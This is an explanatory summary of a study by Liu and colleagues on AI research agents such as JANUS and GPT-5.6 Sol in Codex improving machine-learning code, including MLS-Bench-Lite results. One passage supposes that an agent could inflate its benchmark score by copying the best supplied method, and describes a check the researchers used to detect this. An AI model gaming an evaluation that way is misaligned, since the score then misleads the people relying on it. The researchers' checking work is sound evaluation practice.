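Versions that considered only the immediate gain or only the further experiments did worse than the version that considered both on all three research tasks where Liu and colleagues tried them. One of these tasks was training a small language model faster. In that task, the search turned to more exploratory changes when progress stalled, and improvements followed. This is evidence from only one task, and the improvements might have come anyway.

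These results suggest that "editing" covers two different activities. Agents can usually find some quick gains by tuning the existing code. Larger gains late in a run often require building a replacement for part of the design, so an agent that was really bad at building would struggle to keep improving its code.

The best current agents can improve on strong supplied code. Liu and colleagues also tested JANUS on the 30 tasks of MLS-Bench-Lite. With five hours per task, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex beat every supplied human method on 16 tasks, and on 19 when JANUS was added to Codex.

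An agent could score well on such tasks by copying the best supplied method and changing a few settings. To check for this, Liu and colleagues used a measure from MLS-Bench that averages the scores of the supplied methods, giving more weight to those the agent's solution resembles. If agents only copied, their scores would rise and fall with this average. JANUS still did well where the average was low, so it often beat the methods its code most resembled.

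So the supplied methods didn't cap JANUS's performance. Seeing them could still have kept the agent from finding something better, and the check can't detect that because the agent saw them on every task. Testing for this would require a second set of runs in which the agent gets the same data and evaluation script but none of the human methods.
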